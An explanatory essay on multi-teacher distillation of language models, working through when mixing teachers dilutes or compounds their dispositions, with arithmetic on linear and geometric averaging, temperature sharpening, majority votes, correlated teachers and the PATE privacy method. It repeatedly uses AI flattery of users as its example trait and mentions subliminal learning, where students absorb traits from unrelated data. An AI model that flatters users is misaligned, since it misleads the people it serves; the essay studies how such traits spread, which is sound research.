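# Multi-teacher distillation: does mixing teachers dilute or compound their dispositions?

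## What is mixed, and how to tell dilution from compounding

Multi-teacher distillation trains one language model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of several others, the teachers. A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and writes by picking one token after another. Besides knowledge, the student may pick up its teachers' dispositions, such as a habit of flattering the user or of refusing certain requests. If only one of four teachers flatters users, the other three might cancel the habit, but if all four do, the student might flatter users as much as its teachers do, or more.

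### Three forms of distillation

The simplest form of distillation needs only text. The developer collects the teacher's answers to a set of prompts and trains the student to predict them token by token, as it would learn from human writing. Kim and Rush (2016) introduced the method for machine translation in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*. Ideally the student would match the teacher's probabilities over all possible sentences, but there are exponentially many, so they trained it on the most probable sentence that a search procedure found for each input. They also mention drawing sentences from the teacher at random as an alternative. Neither version requires the developer to see the teacher's probabilities, so the method also works with a commercial model that returns only text.

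The second form uses the probabilities themselves. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation*, give the example of a picture with the label "cat", to which a teacher assigns 0.72 for cat, 0.20 for fox, 0.06 for dog and 0.02 for rabbit. The label alone conveys that the animal is a cat. The four numbers also convey that it looks more like a fox than like a rabbit, and Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, argued that such ratios among the wrong answers reveal a good deal about how a model generalises. For a language model the same idea applies at every token. Write c for the text so far, q for the teacher's probabilities and p for the student's. The student then minimises

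loss = − Σ q(a | c) · log p(a | c),

where the sum runs over every token a in the vocabulary. The loss is lowest when p equals q. *KD4MT* (2026), a survey of distillation for machine translation, gives "soft" distillation as another name for this form and "hard" distillation as a name for training on generated text.

Both of these forms usually train the student on text that somebody else wrote. Once in use, though, the student has to continue its own text, mistakes included. On-policy distillation deals with the mismatch by having the student write the answer and the teacher score it token by token. In one common version, which Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, set out, the score of a token y is

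r = log [ q(y | c) / p(y | c) ].

Suppose the student gave its token a probability of 0.3. If the teacher would have given it 0.6, the score is about +0.7 and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher would have given it 0.01, the score is about −3.4 and training makes the token less likely. Reinforcement learning also works on the student's own text, but it typically gives only one score for the whole answer. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* gives an example in which the student learns that "21" is wrong without learning where its reasoning failed.

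Developers can blend the forms by adjusting the fraction of training text that the student writes, as in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023). According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, the on-policy form has become a core technique of post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. It also changes how a trait can pass from teacher to student, because the teacher only scores text and writes none of it. A negative score does not identify a better token. As Song and Zheng explain, such an update raises the scores of the other tokens in proportion to the probability the student already gave them, so a phrase the student almost never uses gets little direct help even if the teacher strongly prefers it. Versions that compare the whole vocabulary at each step do not have this gap.

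### Dispositions and skills

A disposition, or trait, is a tendency to behave in a certain way across many prompts, while a skill is the ability to get something right. Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, measured one of each in the same students. The skill was accuracy on unseen questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects. They measured the disposition with ManagerBench, a set of scenarios in which the model acts as an operational agent and must either pursue its objective or avoid a stated risk of harm to people. The model's trait rate is the fraction of scenarios in which it avoids the harm. A second set of scenarios puts only property at risk, which helps distinguish concern for people from a general reluctance to act.

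Capabilities and dispositions need separate tests. In *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, Wang (2026) argues that much distillation research wrongly assumes a student that matches its teacher's main score also has the teacher's other relevant properties. Two models can get the same exam questions right and still differ in when they refuse or how they express doubt. Most studies of multi-teacher distillation report exam scores, which alone don't measure dispositions.

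A stylistic habit such as using bullet points fits the definition of a disposition because it is a tendency across many prompts. But evidence that this habit passes from teacher to student is weak evidence that flattery does. Layout is visible in nearly every answer, whereas a trait such as avoiding harm may show only in situations that the training data never contain.

### Why developers use several teachers

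The most obvious reason to mix teachers is coverage. Developers often train separate specialists for mathematics, code and following instructions, but Song and Zheng point out that a company still needs a single model it can deploy. Running all the specialists side by side is possible but expensive. Hinton and colleagues started from the same problem. Averaging the predictions of many models is a simple way to improve almost any system, but it is far too cumbersome to offer to large numbers of users, so they compressed the group into one network. Fang and colleagues add another reason to train a smaller model, which is that licences or privacy rules often restrict where a large model can run or who can access its weights (the numbers that make it up).

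*Exploring Knowledge Purification in Multi-Teacher Knowledge Distillation for LLMs* (2026) describes another attraction of mixing teachers, which is that they offer a broader range of knowledge and of ways to reach an answer. It also lists two drawbacks: generating answers from every teacher takes more resources, and teachers contradict one another. Contradictions are a nuisance when distilling a skill, but they might dilute a trait that only one teacher has.

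### Ways of combining them

In probability averaging, the developer runs every teacher on the same text, averages their next-token probabilities, and trains the student to match the result. Hinton and colleagues allowed either an arithmetic or a geometric mean. Fang and colleagues give a more general version, in which the teachers have weights that sum to one and may vary from prompt to prompt. Averaging is simplest when the teachers split text into the same tokens, but models from different companies often split it differently.

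Interleaving avoids that difficulty because it works on text. The student trains on one corpus in which different teachers wrote different examples, so a teacher's mixing share is the fraction of the data it supplied. That share depends on whether one counts answers or tokens, since a math teacher model that writes at length can supply a modest part of the answers but most of the tokens.

Two interleaved corpora can contain the same share of answers from each teacher but differ in which teacher answered which prompts. Under per-example mixing, every teacher answers every kind of prompt, or the developer picks a teacher at random for each prompt. Under per-corpus mixing, each teacher has its own block or subject, so one might write all the medical answers and another all the code. A teacher that wrote a quarter of the whole corpus could then have written every medical answer, and no other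 teacher's answers would contradict its habits on medical prompts.

The same choice arises when teachers supply scores instead of text. *Language-Specialized Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for Multilingual LLM-Based ASR* (2026) ranks speech-recognition teachers separately for Mandarin, Chinese dialects and English, and assigns a weight to each of the top three places. Weights of (1, 0, 0) use only the best teacher for each language, while two or more positive weights blend teachers. The weighting can also vary within a single response. In an example from *MOPD-Router* (2026), a prompt asks for the sum of the integers from 1 to 100, a check in Python and a final answer in a strict data format. The mathematics teacher gets the most weight on the derivation, the code teacher on the Python and the instruction-following teacher on the formatting.

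A developer can also merge the answers before training. In one method from *Exploring Knowledge Purification*, another language model reads all the teachers' explanations and writes a single consolidated one. The student then learns from the merging model's text instead of the original teachers', so the merging model also acts as a teacher, and its own habits can enter the training data.

Finally, the student can train on one teacher's data and afterwards on the next one's. Order becomes a variable here, because later training can overwrite what earlier training instilled. (Fang and colleagues use "sequential distillation" for a different procedure, a chain in which each student goes on to teach the next.)

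### Measuring what the student inherits

Suppose teacher i has a mixing share wᵢ and shows some trait on a fraction rᵢ of a set of test prompts. If the student only reproduced the mix, we might expect it to show the trait at the weighted average of the teachers' rates, Σ wᵢrᵢ. But the student had its own tendencies before distillation, and extra training on almost any material can change them.

The remedy is a matched control, a second copy of the same student trained in the same way on data from teachers without the trait. Tang and Yen's experiment is a good example, though each of its students had only one teacher. They trained copies of one base model to be more accepting or more avoidant of harm, and kept the original as a reference. All the versions answered the same science questions. Tang and Yen kept only the questions that every version had answered correctly at least once, then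 trained students on the resulting sets of answers using the same procedure. The student trained on the original model's answers is the control. A comparison with the untrained student would not separate the effect of the teacher's trait from the effect of training on thousands of science answers. Reading the data and removing suspicious passages would not be enough either, because students can acquire traits from material unrelated to those traits. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) examines this phenomenon, which it calls subliminal learning.

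Write s for the student's trait rate, c for the control's, and rᵢ⁰ for the rate of the trait-free teacher that takes teacher i's place in the control's training. The two quantities to compare are

student's shift = s − c

teachers' average shift = Σ wᵢ(rᵢ − rᵢ⁰).

The teachers need their own baseline, because c would cancel if it were subtracted from both sides. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) offers a precedent with a single teacher, reporting the student's shift as a fraction of the teacher's shift from the base model.

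Dilution means that a student trained on a mix of teachers shows one teacher's idiosyncratic trait less than a student trained on that teacher alone would. Absolute compounding means that the student's shift on a shared trait, one that all or most of the teachers have, is larger than the teachers' average shift. Relative compounding is the weaker form, in which the shared trait gets no stronger but makes up more of what the student inherits because the idiosyncratic traits have shrunk.

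An invented example distinguishes these. Four teachers have equal shares. Each flatters the user on half of the test prompts, and only teacher A tends to use nautical metaphors. The figures are percentages of test prompts, with the shift from the trait-free baseline in brackets.

| | Flattery (shared) | Nautical metaphors (idiosyncratic) |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher A | 50 | 40 |
| Teachers B, C and D, each | 50 | 0 |
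| The same teachers without the traits | 10 | 0 |
| Average of the four teachers | 50 (+40) | 10 (+10) |
| Matched control student | 15 | 0 |
| Student of A alone | 55 (+40) | 40 (+40) |
| Student of all four, relative compounding | 55 (+40) | 10 (+10) |
| Student of all four, absolute compounding | 70 (+55) | 10 (+10) |

In both mixed students the metaphors have fallen from 40 to 10, which is dilution. The first mixed student flatters on 55 per cent of prompts, compared with the teachers' 50, but mixing has not amplified its flattery. It would have flattered on 15 per cent of prompts anyway, five points more than the trait-free teachers, so its teachers added 40 points, which is also their own margin over the trait-free teachers. Flattery does make up a larger share of the total shift, rising from half in the student of A alone (40 points of 80) to four fifths in the first mixed student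 (40 of 50). Only in the last row has mixing pushed a student further towards flattery than its teachers' average.

Relative compounding therefore needs no special mechanism. It occurs whenever idiosyncratic traits shrink more than shared ones, even if both weaken. A student that took on half of every shift would have shifts of +20 and +5, with flattery still four fifths of the total, yet its users would encounter less flattery than its teachers' users. Absolute compounding is more worrying and harder to establish, because teachers with commercial histories seldom have a trait-free version for comparison. Without one, an investigator has to use the untrained student, or a student distilled from another model, as a rough control.

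If the corpus stays the same size, a student of four teachers sees only a quarter as many examples from A. The metaphors may then fade because there are too few of them, whatever B, C and D write, and this would look like dilution by the other teachers. Comparing this student with one trained on A's quarter alone would distinguish the two explanations.

The way investigators sample answers can also produce results that look like compounding. A model that chooses the flattering one of two answers 60 per cent of the time will appear to flatter every time if investigators record only its most probable answer, so they need to use the same sampling settings for teachers and students. A developer can exaggerate flattery in the training data in a similar way by keeping only each teacher's most probable answer, a method Kim and Rush used for translations. The student would then really flatter more,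 but mixing would not be the cause, because a student of one teacher could show the same increase.

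## What the arithmetic of averaging predicts

If a student has unlimited capacity and reaches the lowest possible training loss, its behaviour on the training prompts can be calculated from the loss function and the teachers' probabilities. Training on interleaved text produces an ordinary weighted average of the teachers. On-policy distillation from several teachers at once produces a geometric average, which weakens traits unique to one teacher much more. Neither average strengthens a simple yes-or-no trait that all the teachers show equally often. However, developers can strengthen such a trait through the way they sample answers, take votes and repeat the process.

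### The ordinary average

As before, write qᵢ for the probabilities of teacher i, wᵢ for its mixing share and p for the student's probabilities, and treat a whole answer y as a single choice. Suppose the developer picks teacher i with probability wᵢ for each prompt and keeps what it writes. The student's expected loss is

loss = − Σᵢ wᵢ Σ qᵢ(y) · log p(y) = − Σ m(y) · log p(y), where m(y) = Σᵢ wᵢqᵢ(y)

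and the sums without a subscript run over all possible answers. The right-hand side is the loss for learning from one imaginary teacher with probabilities m. That loss is lowest when the student matches its teacher, so the optimum is p = m. Statisticians call m a mixture, or linear pool. Probability averaging uses m as its target directly, so with enough data it leads to the same student as interleaving.

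Flouro and Chadwick (2026), in *Multi-Teacher Ensemble Distillation*, advise developers to train on the averaged target instead of on each teacher's target separately, partly because the loss is lower. For a linear pool, though, the gap between the two losses depends only on how much the teachers disagree, not on the student's probabilities, so both losses have the same optimum.

If four teachers have equal shares, and teacher A shows a trait on 80 per cent of occasions while the other three show it on 2 per cent, averaging predicts that their student will show it on 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 2 = 21.5 per cent. A student of A alone would show it on 80 per cent, so mixing dilutes the trait by as much as A's share implies. If all four teachers show a trait on 60 per cent of occasions, the student does too.

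### The geometric average

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p · log(p/q), measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise, and it generally changes if p and q trade places. Training on the teachers' text amounts to minimising Σ wᵢKL(qᵢ‖p), with the teachers in front. In on-policy distillation the student writes the text, which puts the student in front. If every teacher scores every answer, the quantity to minimise is

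Σ wᵢKL(p‖qᵢ) = Σ p · log p − Σ p · Σᵢ wᵢ log qᵢ = KL(p‖g) − log Z,

where g is the product of the teachers' probabilities, each raised to the power wᵢ, divided by the constant Z that makes the result sum to one. *Distill What You Trust* (2026) gives this identity for token probabilities. Z does not depend on the student, so the minimum lies at p = g, the normalised geometric mean of the teachers.

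For a yes-or-no trait, taking the geometric mean means averaging log odds instead of probabilities, as *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) explains for forecasts by several experts. Teacher A's odds of showing the trait are 4 to 1, and each of the other three has odds of 1 to 49. The geometric mean of these odds is 4^0.25 × (1/49)^0.75, or about 1 to 13, which is a probability of 7 per cent, compared with 21.5 per cent for the mixture. If all four teachers are at 60 per cent, the geometric mean is again 60 per cent.

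The gap between the two averages widens when the other teachers show the trait less often. Suppose B, C and D show A's trait once in ten thousand times instead of once in fifty. The mixture falls only from 21.5 to 20 per cent, while the geometric mean falls from 7 to 0.14 per cent. Under the geometric mean, a single teacher can also largely suppress a trait that the rest have. With three teachers at 60 per cent and one at 0.01 per cent, the mixture gives 45 per cent and the geometric mean 12. *DemoPSD* (2026), which blends a teacher's probabilities with the student's own, uses a geometric target partly because a token then gets substantial weight only when both models support it.

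Many on-policy systems with several teachers don't compute this average. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a standard set-up in which a routing rule sends each prompt to the teacher for its subject, so only one teacher scores each answer. The geometric mean applies when teachers score the same text.

### When there are more than two possible answers

The geometric mean works on particular answers, not on traits, so treating a trait as yes or no can hide a change in how often it appears. Suppose two teachers with equal weight each open with flattery 60 per cent of the time. The first answers plainly 38 per cent of the time and asks a question back 2 per cent of the time, while the second does the reverse. The ordinary average leaves flattery at 60 per cent. The geometric mean raises it to 77 per cent, which is absolute compounding produced by averaging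 alone. This happens because flattery is the only opening that both teachers often use, and the geometric mean sharply reduces the probability of any opening that either teacher rarely uses.

Geometric averaging can also shrink a shared trait. Suppose two teachers each flatter 60 per cent of the time and answer plainly 40 per cent of the time, but have different favourite compliments. Each uses its own favourite in 57 per cent of answers and the other's in 3 per cent. Because each teacher gives the other's favourite a low probability, the geometric mean reduces flattery to about 40 per cent. Whether a shared trait grows or shrinks under geometric averaging depends on whether the teachers agree on how to express it. Under ordinary averaging, flattery stays at 60 per cent in both cases.

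Flouro and Chadwick propose five axioms that any sensible rule for combining teachers must satisfy. The result must be a valid set of probabilities. If every teacher gives a token a positive probability, the result must too. Shifting weight towards a teacher that gives a token a higher probability must raise that token's probability in the result. Small changes in the inputs must cause only small changes in the output, and the teachers' temperatures (a setting explained below) must have a consistent effect. They say both the linear and the geometric pool satisfy these axioms. The axioms therefore don't determine whether teacher A's trait should come out at 21.5 per cent or at 7.

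They also derive the safety property that a token's combined probability cannot exceed the highest probability any teacher gives it. The proof treats the result as a weighted average, so it covers the linear pool but not the geometric one. If the second teacher's flattery in the first example above drops from 60 to 59 per cent, the geometric mean is still 77 per cent, which is higher than either teacher's figure. This example also conflicts with the axiom about weights, since giving all the weight to the more flattering teacher lowers the result from 77 to 60 per cent. Neither problem arises when there are only two possible answers.

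### Sharpening

Models often generate text at probabilities that differ from the ones they learned. A setting called temperature, T, raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. At T = 0.5, which squares each probability, a trait the model learned to show 60 per cent of the time appears 69 per cent of the time, since 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16) = 0.69. If a new student learns from that text and its developer also samples it at 0.5, the rate rises to 84 per cent, and another round raises it to 96 per cent. Always choosing the most likely answer raises it to 100 per cent in the first round.

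The same squaring cuts teacher A's diluted trait from 21.5 to 7 per cent. (The geometric mean also came to about 7, but that is a coincidence.) The trait falls only if the developer lowers the temperature of the student, after the teachers have been mixed, rather than the temperature of the teachers. Teacher A on its own is at 80 per cent, and sampling it at 0.5 raises that to 94. Since teacher A supplies a quarter of the corpus, the trait would then appear in 23.6 per cent of it.

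| Trait rate, per cent | All four teachers at 60 | One teacher at 80, three at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 60 | 21.5 |
| Geometric mean | 60 | 7.1 |
| Teachers sampled at temperature 0.5, then mixed | 69 | 23.6 |
| Mixed student sampled at temperature 0.5 | 69 | 7.0 |
| The same, repeated for a second generation | 84 | 0.6 |
| Likeliest answer of the mixed student | 100 | 0 |

The shared trait would rise just as much in a student of any one of the four teachers, so mixing changes the outcome only for the idiosyncratic trait. Sharpening would strengthen that trait in a student of A alone, but averaging A with the other three teachers lowers the trait's probability below one half, and sharpening then nearly eliminates it.

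With two possible answers, sharpening raises a trait's rate if it starts above one half and lowers it if it starts below, regardless of how many teachers have the trait. If all four teachers show a trait at 40 per cent, sharpening reduces it to 31. An idiosyncratic trait can grow if its teacher dominates the mix. When A has a 70 per cent share, its trait is at 57 per cent in the mixed student and 63 after sharpening. With more than two possible answers, the most likely one gains even if it starts below one half.

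These figures also assume that the model sometimes flatters and sometimes doesn't when given the same prompt. A model could instead flatter on 60 per cent of prompts because it always flatters about poems and never about code, in which case changing the temperature would have no effect. The same 60 per cent rate can therefore compound or stay the same, and an investigator has to sample each prompt several times to tell which to expect.

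### Majority votes

Developers sometimes put the same question to several models and keep the majority answer. If five teachers each show a trait 60 per cent of the time, independently of one another on any given prompt, at least three of them show it 68 per cent of the time. A student trained on the winning answers learns the higher rate. Unlike a change in temperature, a vote among different teachers requires a mix, so here combining teachers does compound the traits they share. It also nearly eliminates traits they don't share. If one teacher shows a trait 80 per cent of the time and the other four show it 2 per cent of the time, the average rate is 17.6 per cent, but the majority shows the trait in only 0.2 per cent of cases.

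More independent teachers would push the 68 per cent towards 100. Real teachers are not independent, and *Odds Law* (2026) derives what their vote converges to. Its theorem is about errors but applies equally to traits. With very many voters, the majority is wrong in exactly the situations where each voter is more likely than not to be wrong. If a voter's chance of being wrong stays on the same side of one half in every situation, correlation only slows the convergence. But if the teachers all flatter about poems and never about code, the vote will do the same, however many teachers take part.

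*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) gives a formula for the intermediate cases. It treats each model's answer as the sum of a random influence common to all models and a private one, with ρ as the common influence's share of the variance. If each teacher shows a trait 60 per cent of the time, the formula implies that the trait's frequency under a vote approaches 79 per cent as teachers are added when ρ is 0.1, but only 63 per cent when ρ is 0.6. A vote therefore changes the trait's frequency less when the teachers are more alike, and not at all when their answers are identical.

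The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) notes that when voters are correlated, a majority vote can be wrong more often than its average member, but never more than twice as often, so a vote can at most double the average rate of a trait. Suppose three of five teachers flatter on the same half of the prompts and the other two never flatter. The teachers' average rate of flattery is 30 per cent, while the majority vote flatters on 50 per cent of prompts.

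Correlated errors weaken votes among current models, at least for skills. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent, because models that got a question wrong mostly chose the same wrong option.

### The effective number of teachers

Correlation limits ordinary averaging too, and a standard formula gives the amount. Compare each teacher with some reference, such as a careful human's answers, and record how far its chance of flattering departs from the reference on each prompt. Suppose the departures have variance σ² from prompt to prompt, and the correlation between any two teachers is ρ. With N teachers at equal weight, the variance of their average is

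(1/N²) · [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/N.

The second term shrinks as teachers join, but the first stays. Setting the total equal to σ²/M and solving for M gives the number of independent teachers that would average out as well:

M = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

Five teachers with a correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to 5/3.4, or about 1.5, independent teachers. Adding more teachers cannot raise this figure above 1/ρ, which is about 1.7 here. *Odds Law* gives the example of a thousand voters with a correlation of 0.1, who are equivalent to about ten independent voters. *Hidden Clones* (2026) traces the formula to Kish's 1965 work and applies it to families of related models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) applies it to language models that act as judges.

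Averaging can produce relative compounding even without sharpening. When ρ is 0.6, the departures the teachers share make up 60 per cent of one teacher's variance. In the average of five teachers, they make up 0.6/0.68, or 88 per cent, although their absolute size has not changed.

The number of teachers matters little by itself. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out that splitting one member of a pool into identical copies that share its weight changes neither the linear nor the geometric average. Five near-copies with equal weights act as one teacher with their combined weight. A developer who adds three versions of the same model to a mix of four others raises that model's share, so its quirks may no longer be a small minority. Flouro and Chadwick suggest choosing teachers with different training data and architectures and giving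 less weight to highly correlated pairs.

The variance formula leaves out any bias the teachers share, which they can have even when their fluctuations are uncorrelated. If every teacher flatters on ten percentage points more prompts than the reference, the average does too, and this constant excess adds nothing to the variance or the correlation.

### Why more data does not remove a common bias

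A larger corpus makes the student's estimate of its teachers' behaviour more precise. If the teachers flatter 60 per cent of the time, the rate in a sample of 100 answers is typically off by about 5 points, and in a sample of 10,000 by about half a point. More data therefore brings the estimate closer to 60 per cent, even if the right rate is 10 per cent.

Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026), in *Residual-as-Teacher*, proved a strong version of this for a single teacher. They studied regression, in which a model predicts a number from some inputs. The teacher's method had a fixed bias, and the student had to work on a different range of inputs from the teacher's. For some of these problems, they showed that a student that matches the teacher's predictions keeps an error above a fixed positive level at any sample size, even when tuned as well as possible.

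Yamamoto and Wainwright's alternative trains the same biased teacher to predict the student's errors on examples with known answers. The student corrects itself by the predicted error, and the process repeats. Suppose the teacher's estimates are always 80 per cent of the true value, and the true value is 10. A student that copies the teacher stays at 8. Under the alternative, a student starting at 0 has an error of 10, which the teacher estimates as 8, so the student moves to 8. The remaining error is 2, which the teacher estimates as 1.6, so the student moves to 9.6, and then to 9.92 in the next round. The student keeps getting closer because the bias applies to a smaller error each time. They proved that, in their setting, this procedure improves with more data at the best rate any method could achieve. Their simulations and an image-classification experiment agreed with the theory.

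In *Iterative Calibration and Learning*, Hu, Zhang and Simchi-Levi (2026) extended the argument to models that write token by token. They constructed a case in which the teacher is better than every possible student, yet a gap remains between the student trained by direct matching and the best achievable student, even with unlimited data. Their remedy is to correct the teacher with verified scores on one set of prompts and train the student on another. This assumes that a single set of parameters describes good behaviour on both sets.

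Neither result concerns several teachers, but both extend easily to the ordinary average. If teacher i has weight wᵢ and bias bᵢ, the mixture has bias Σ wᵢbᵢ, so biases in opposite directions cancel and a shared bias remains. Both remedies use information from outside the teachers, which is available for mathematics problems but less obviously for dispositions. Correcting flattery this way would require someone to supply example answers with the right amount of it.

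Adding human data also dilutes a bias the teachers share, but only because the humans act as one more teacher that lacks it. The loss that Fang and colleagues treat as classical adds the teacher's term, weighted by λ, to the ordinary loss on real labels. Its optimum for each prompt is (human rate + λ · teachers' rate)/(1 + λ). If λ is 1, human writers who flatter 10 per cent of the time and teachers that flatter 60 per cent of the time produce a student that flatters 35 per cent of the time.

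### A student with leanings of its own

The calculations so far leave out what the student was like before training. Models of language change include it. They describe iterated learning, in which each generation learns from the speech of the previous one. Each learner is Bayesian, meaning that it starts with a prior (a degree of belief in each possible language) and updates it on what it hears. Griffiths and Kalish, in *A Bayesian View of Language Evolution by Iterated Learning*, showed that over many generations such learners end up with the languages their prior favours.

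An invented example shows why. Suppose a student's prior is worth s examples with a trait rate of 10 per cent, and the student sees n examples from teachers with a rate of 21.5 per cent. Its estimate is (s · 10 + n · 21.5)/(s + n). If s and n are both 100, the estimate is 15.75 per cent, and the prior counts as much as the teachers' examples. If n is 10,000, the estimate is 21.4 per cent, and the prior hardly counts. But if this student teaches another with the same prior and the same number of examples, and so on, the gap between the trait rate and the prior's 10 per cent shrinks by about 1 per cent each generation. After a hundred generations, nearly two thirds of the gap has gone.

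Smith (2009), in *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents*, asked whether this holds when a learner hears more than one speaker. His simplest model has two grammars, and each speaker uses its own grammar's form 95 per cent of the time. A learner hears a few utterances, updates its prior and picks a grammar at random, with probabilities equal to its updated beliefs. If each learner has one teacher and a 60 per cent prior for the first grammar, 60 per cent of the population ends up using that grammar. When learners hear several speakers, one grammar takes over the population.

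The reason is that learning sharpens small majorities. Suppose a learner hears two utterances in one form and one in the other. If the learner assumes that all three came from a single grammar, the majority form's grammar is 0.95/0.05 = 19 times as likely as its rival, even though the learner heard the forms in a ratio of only 2 to 1. A learner with no prior preference therefore adopts that grammar 95 per cent of the time. Over generations, a small lead grows until nearly everyone has the same grammar.

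In Smith's figures, the strength of the prior then matters little. When both grammars start equally common and each learner hears three utterances, a prior of 51 per cent for one grammar leads to 97.8 per cent of the population using it, and a prior of 90 per cent leads to 99.3 per cent. Even with a prior of 60 per cent, the favoured grammar loses if fewer than about 44.65 per cent of speakers use it at the start. More data makes the winning grammar more dominant, because a larger sample from several speakers shows more reliably which grammar is in the majority.

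The apparent strong compounding depends on the learner having to choose one grammar, a limitation Smith acknowledged. In 2010 David Burkett and Griffiths let learners acquire several languages instead. According to the abstract in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, the prior again shapes the outcome, as in the earlier result, when learners have a strong enough expectation of hearing several languages. *Bias and population structure in the actuation of sound change* (2015) makes a related objection to models in which learners choose between discrete variants, because learning the sounds of a language involves learning distributions over continuous quantities.

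A language model is closer to Burkett and Griffiths's learner. Its training loss is lowest when it gives a probability of 21.5 per cent to a form that appears 21.5 per cent of the time, so the loss itself does not push one form to take over. Low temperatures and voting add the conformity that Smith's learners had by assumption. People also tend to make inconsistent grammatical forms more regular as they learn them, according to evidence cited by Reali and Griffiths (2009), which includes learners of sign language whose teachers were inconsistent.

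After a single round of distillation on a large corpus, the mix of teachers should outweigh the student's earlier leanings on prompts like those in the corpus. Those leanings can decide the outcome when there are few examples, when the process runs for many generations without fresh outside data, or when the test prompts are unlike anything the teachers answered, as is common when testing dispositions.

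### Where real students depart from the formulas

The derivations treated a whole answer as one choice, but models write token by token, and averaging at each token can give a different result. Suppose teacher A opens every answer with "Ahoy" and closes it with "Fair winds", and the other three teachers never use either phrase. A student trained on interleaved text from all four can learn that the phrases go together, because every answer that starts with "Ahoy" is one of A's. It then writes both phrases in a quarter of its answers and neither in the rest. If the developer instead averages the four teachers' probabilities at every token with fixed weights, "Fair winds" appears a quarter of the time whatever the opening was. Each phrase is as common as before, but 44 per cent of answers now contain at least one of them, compared with 25 per cent under interleaving. An investigator who counts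 answers containing either phrase would therefore find the trait nearly twice as often.

Geometric averaging can also give different results token by token than over whole answers. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) proves that the exact optimum over whole answers multiplies each token's geometric mean by a look-ahead factor, which is smaller when the teachers will disagree about what follows. The two teachers in the earlier example both flatter 60 per cent of the time but with different compliments, and their geometric mean over whole answers flatters about 40 per cent of the time. If the first token decides whether to flatter and later tokens decide how, averaging token by token leaves the rate at 60 per cent, because both teachers give flattery the same probability at that first token. Only the look-ahead factor lowers it to about 40 per cent. A training update that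 treats the student's sampled text as fixed, as in *Distill What You Trust*, omits this factor.

A student too small to reproduce a mixture of teachers can only approximate it, in ways the arithmetic of averaging doesn't predict. The result depends partly on the direction of the KL divergence used in training. *Rethinking Reverse KL as Adaptive Entropy Distillation* (2026) explains that forward KL pushes the student to cover everything the teacher might write, which can leave it somewhere in the middle, while reverse KL pushes it to concentrate on the outputs the teacher gives the highest probability. Given one formal and one chatty teacher, a student trained with forward KL might write in a blend that neither teacher would use, while one trained with reverse KL might settle on one of the two voices.

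Training may also stop short of the optimum. In on-policy training, a trait the student almost never shows may stay rare even if the geometric mean of its teachers' probabilities for that trait is high. Reaching the optimum on the training prompts also guarantees nothing about other prompts, as Flouro and Chadwick concede, and this is the most serious gap for dispositions. When students train on science answers, as Tang and Yen's did, their chance of avoiding harm never enters the training loss, so these formulas do not predict how averaging several such teachers would affect it.

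## Experiments with ensembles outside language models

An ensemble is a group of models whose answers a developer combines, usually by averaging their probabilities or counting their votes. Experiments with ensembles of image classifiers mostly match what the arithmetic of averaging and voting predicts, which is that mistakes made by only one member tend to cancel, while mistakes made by most members remain. The experiments also found two effects that a simple average hides: the damage done by a minority of faulty teachers can vary greatly with how they err, and combining models can help some groups of people more than others.

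### Limiting the influence of one teacher

*Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* (Papernot, Abadi and colleagues, 2016) proposed Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE), which explicitly guards against any single teacher shaping the student. It was designed to protect privacy, for example when a hospital wants to release a model that learned from patient records without revealing anything about a particular patient.

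The developer splits the sensitive records into separate parts and trains one teacher on each, so every record reaches only one teacher. The teachers then classify unlabeled public images. For each image, the developer counts the votes for each label, adds a random number to each count, and keeps only the label with the highest total. The developer trains a student on these images and labels, then releases the student and keeps the teachers secret.

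Without the random numbers, one teacher could decide a close vote, and the outcome might then reveal something about its records. With them, the method satisfies a standard called differential privacy:

P(outcome) ≤ e^ε · P(outcome if one record had been different) + δ

A small ε means that one record makes little difference, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. The proof assumes that changing one record could change its teacher's answers in any way, so the limit also covers replacing a whole teacher with one that has a strange habit. In the experiments, the random numbers had an average size of 20 votes, and the theorem then gives an ε of 0.1 per label. At that ε, replacing one teacher can change the probability of a given label by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.11.

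The limit loosens as the student learns from more labels. For a student trained on 100 labels to recognize handwritten digits, the total ε was 2.04, so replacing one teacher could make any given result up to 7.7 times as likely. For a student trained on 1,000 labels to recognize house numbers, ε was 8.19 and the factor about 3,600, which rules out very little. The limit also loosens when several teachers share a trait. Replacing ten teachers can change the probability of a single label by a factor of up to 2.7, and replacing a hundred by up to about 22,000. PATE therefore restricts traits peculiar to one teacher but offers no practical protection against traits that many teachers share.

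Papernot and colleagues used 250 teachers for each task. The percentages below are accuracy on test images.

| | Handwritten digits | House numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Average teacher | 83.9 | 83.2 |
| Noisy vote of 250 teachers | 93.2 | 87.8 |
| Student | 98.0 | 90.7 |
| One model trained on all the records | 99.2 | 92.8 |

The vote was more accurate than the average teacher because the teachers made different mistakes. The student was more accurate still because it also learned from many unlabelled images, using a technique that works well when the classes are visually distinct.

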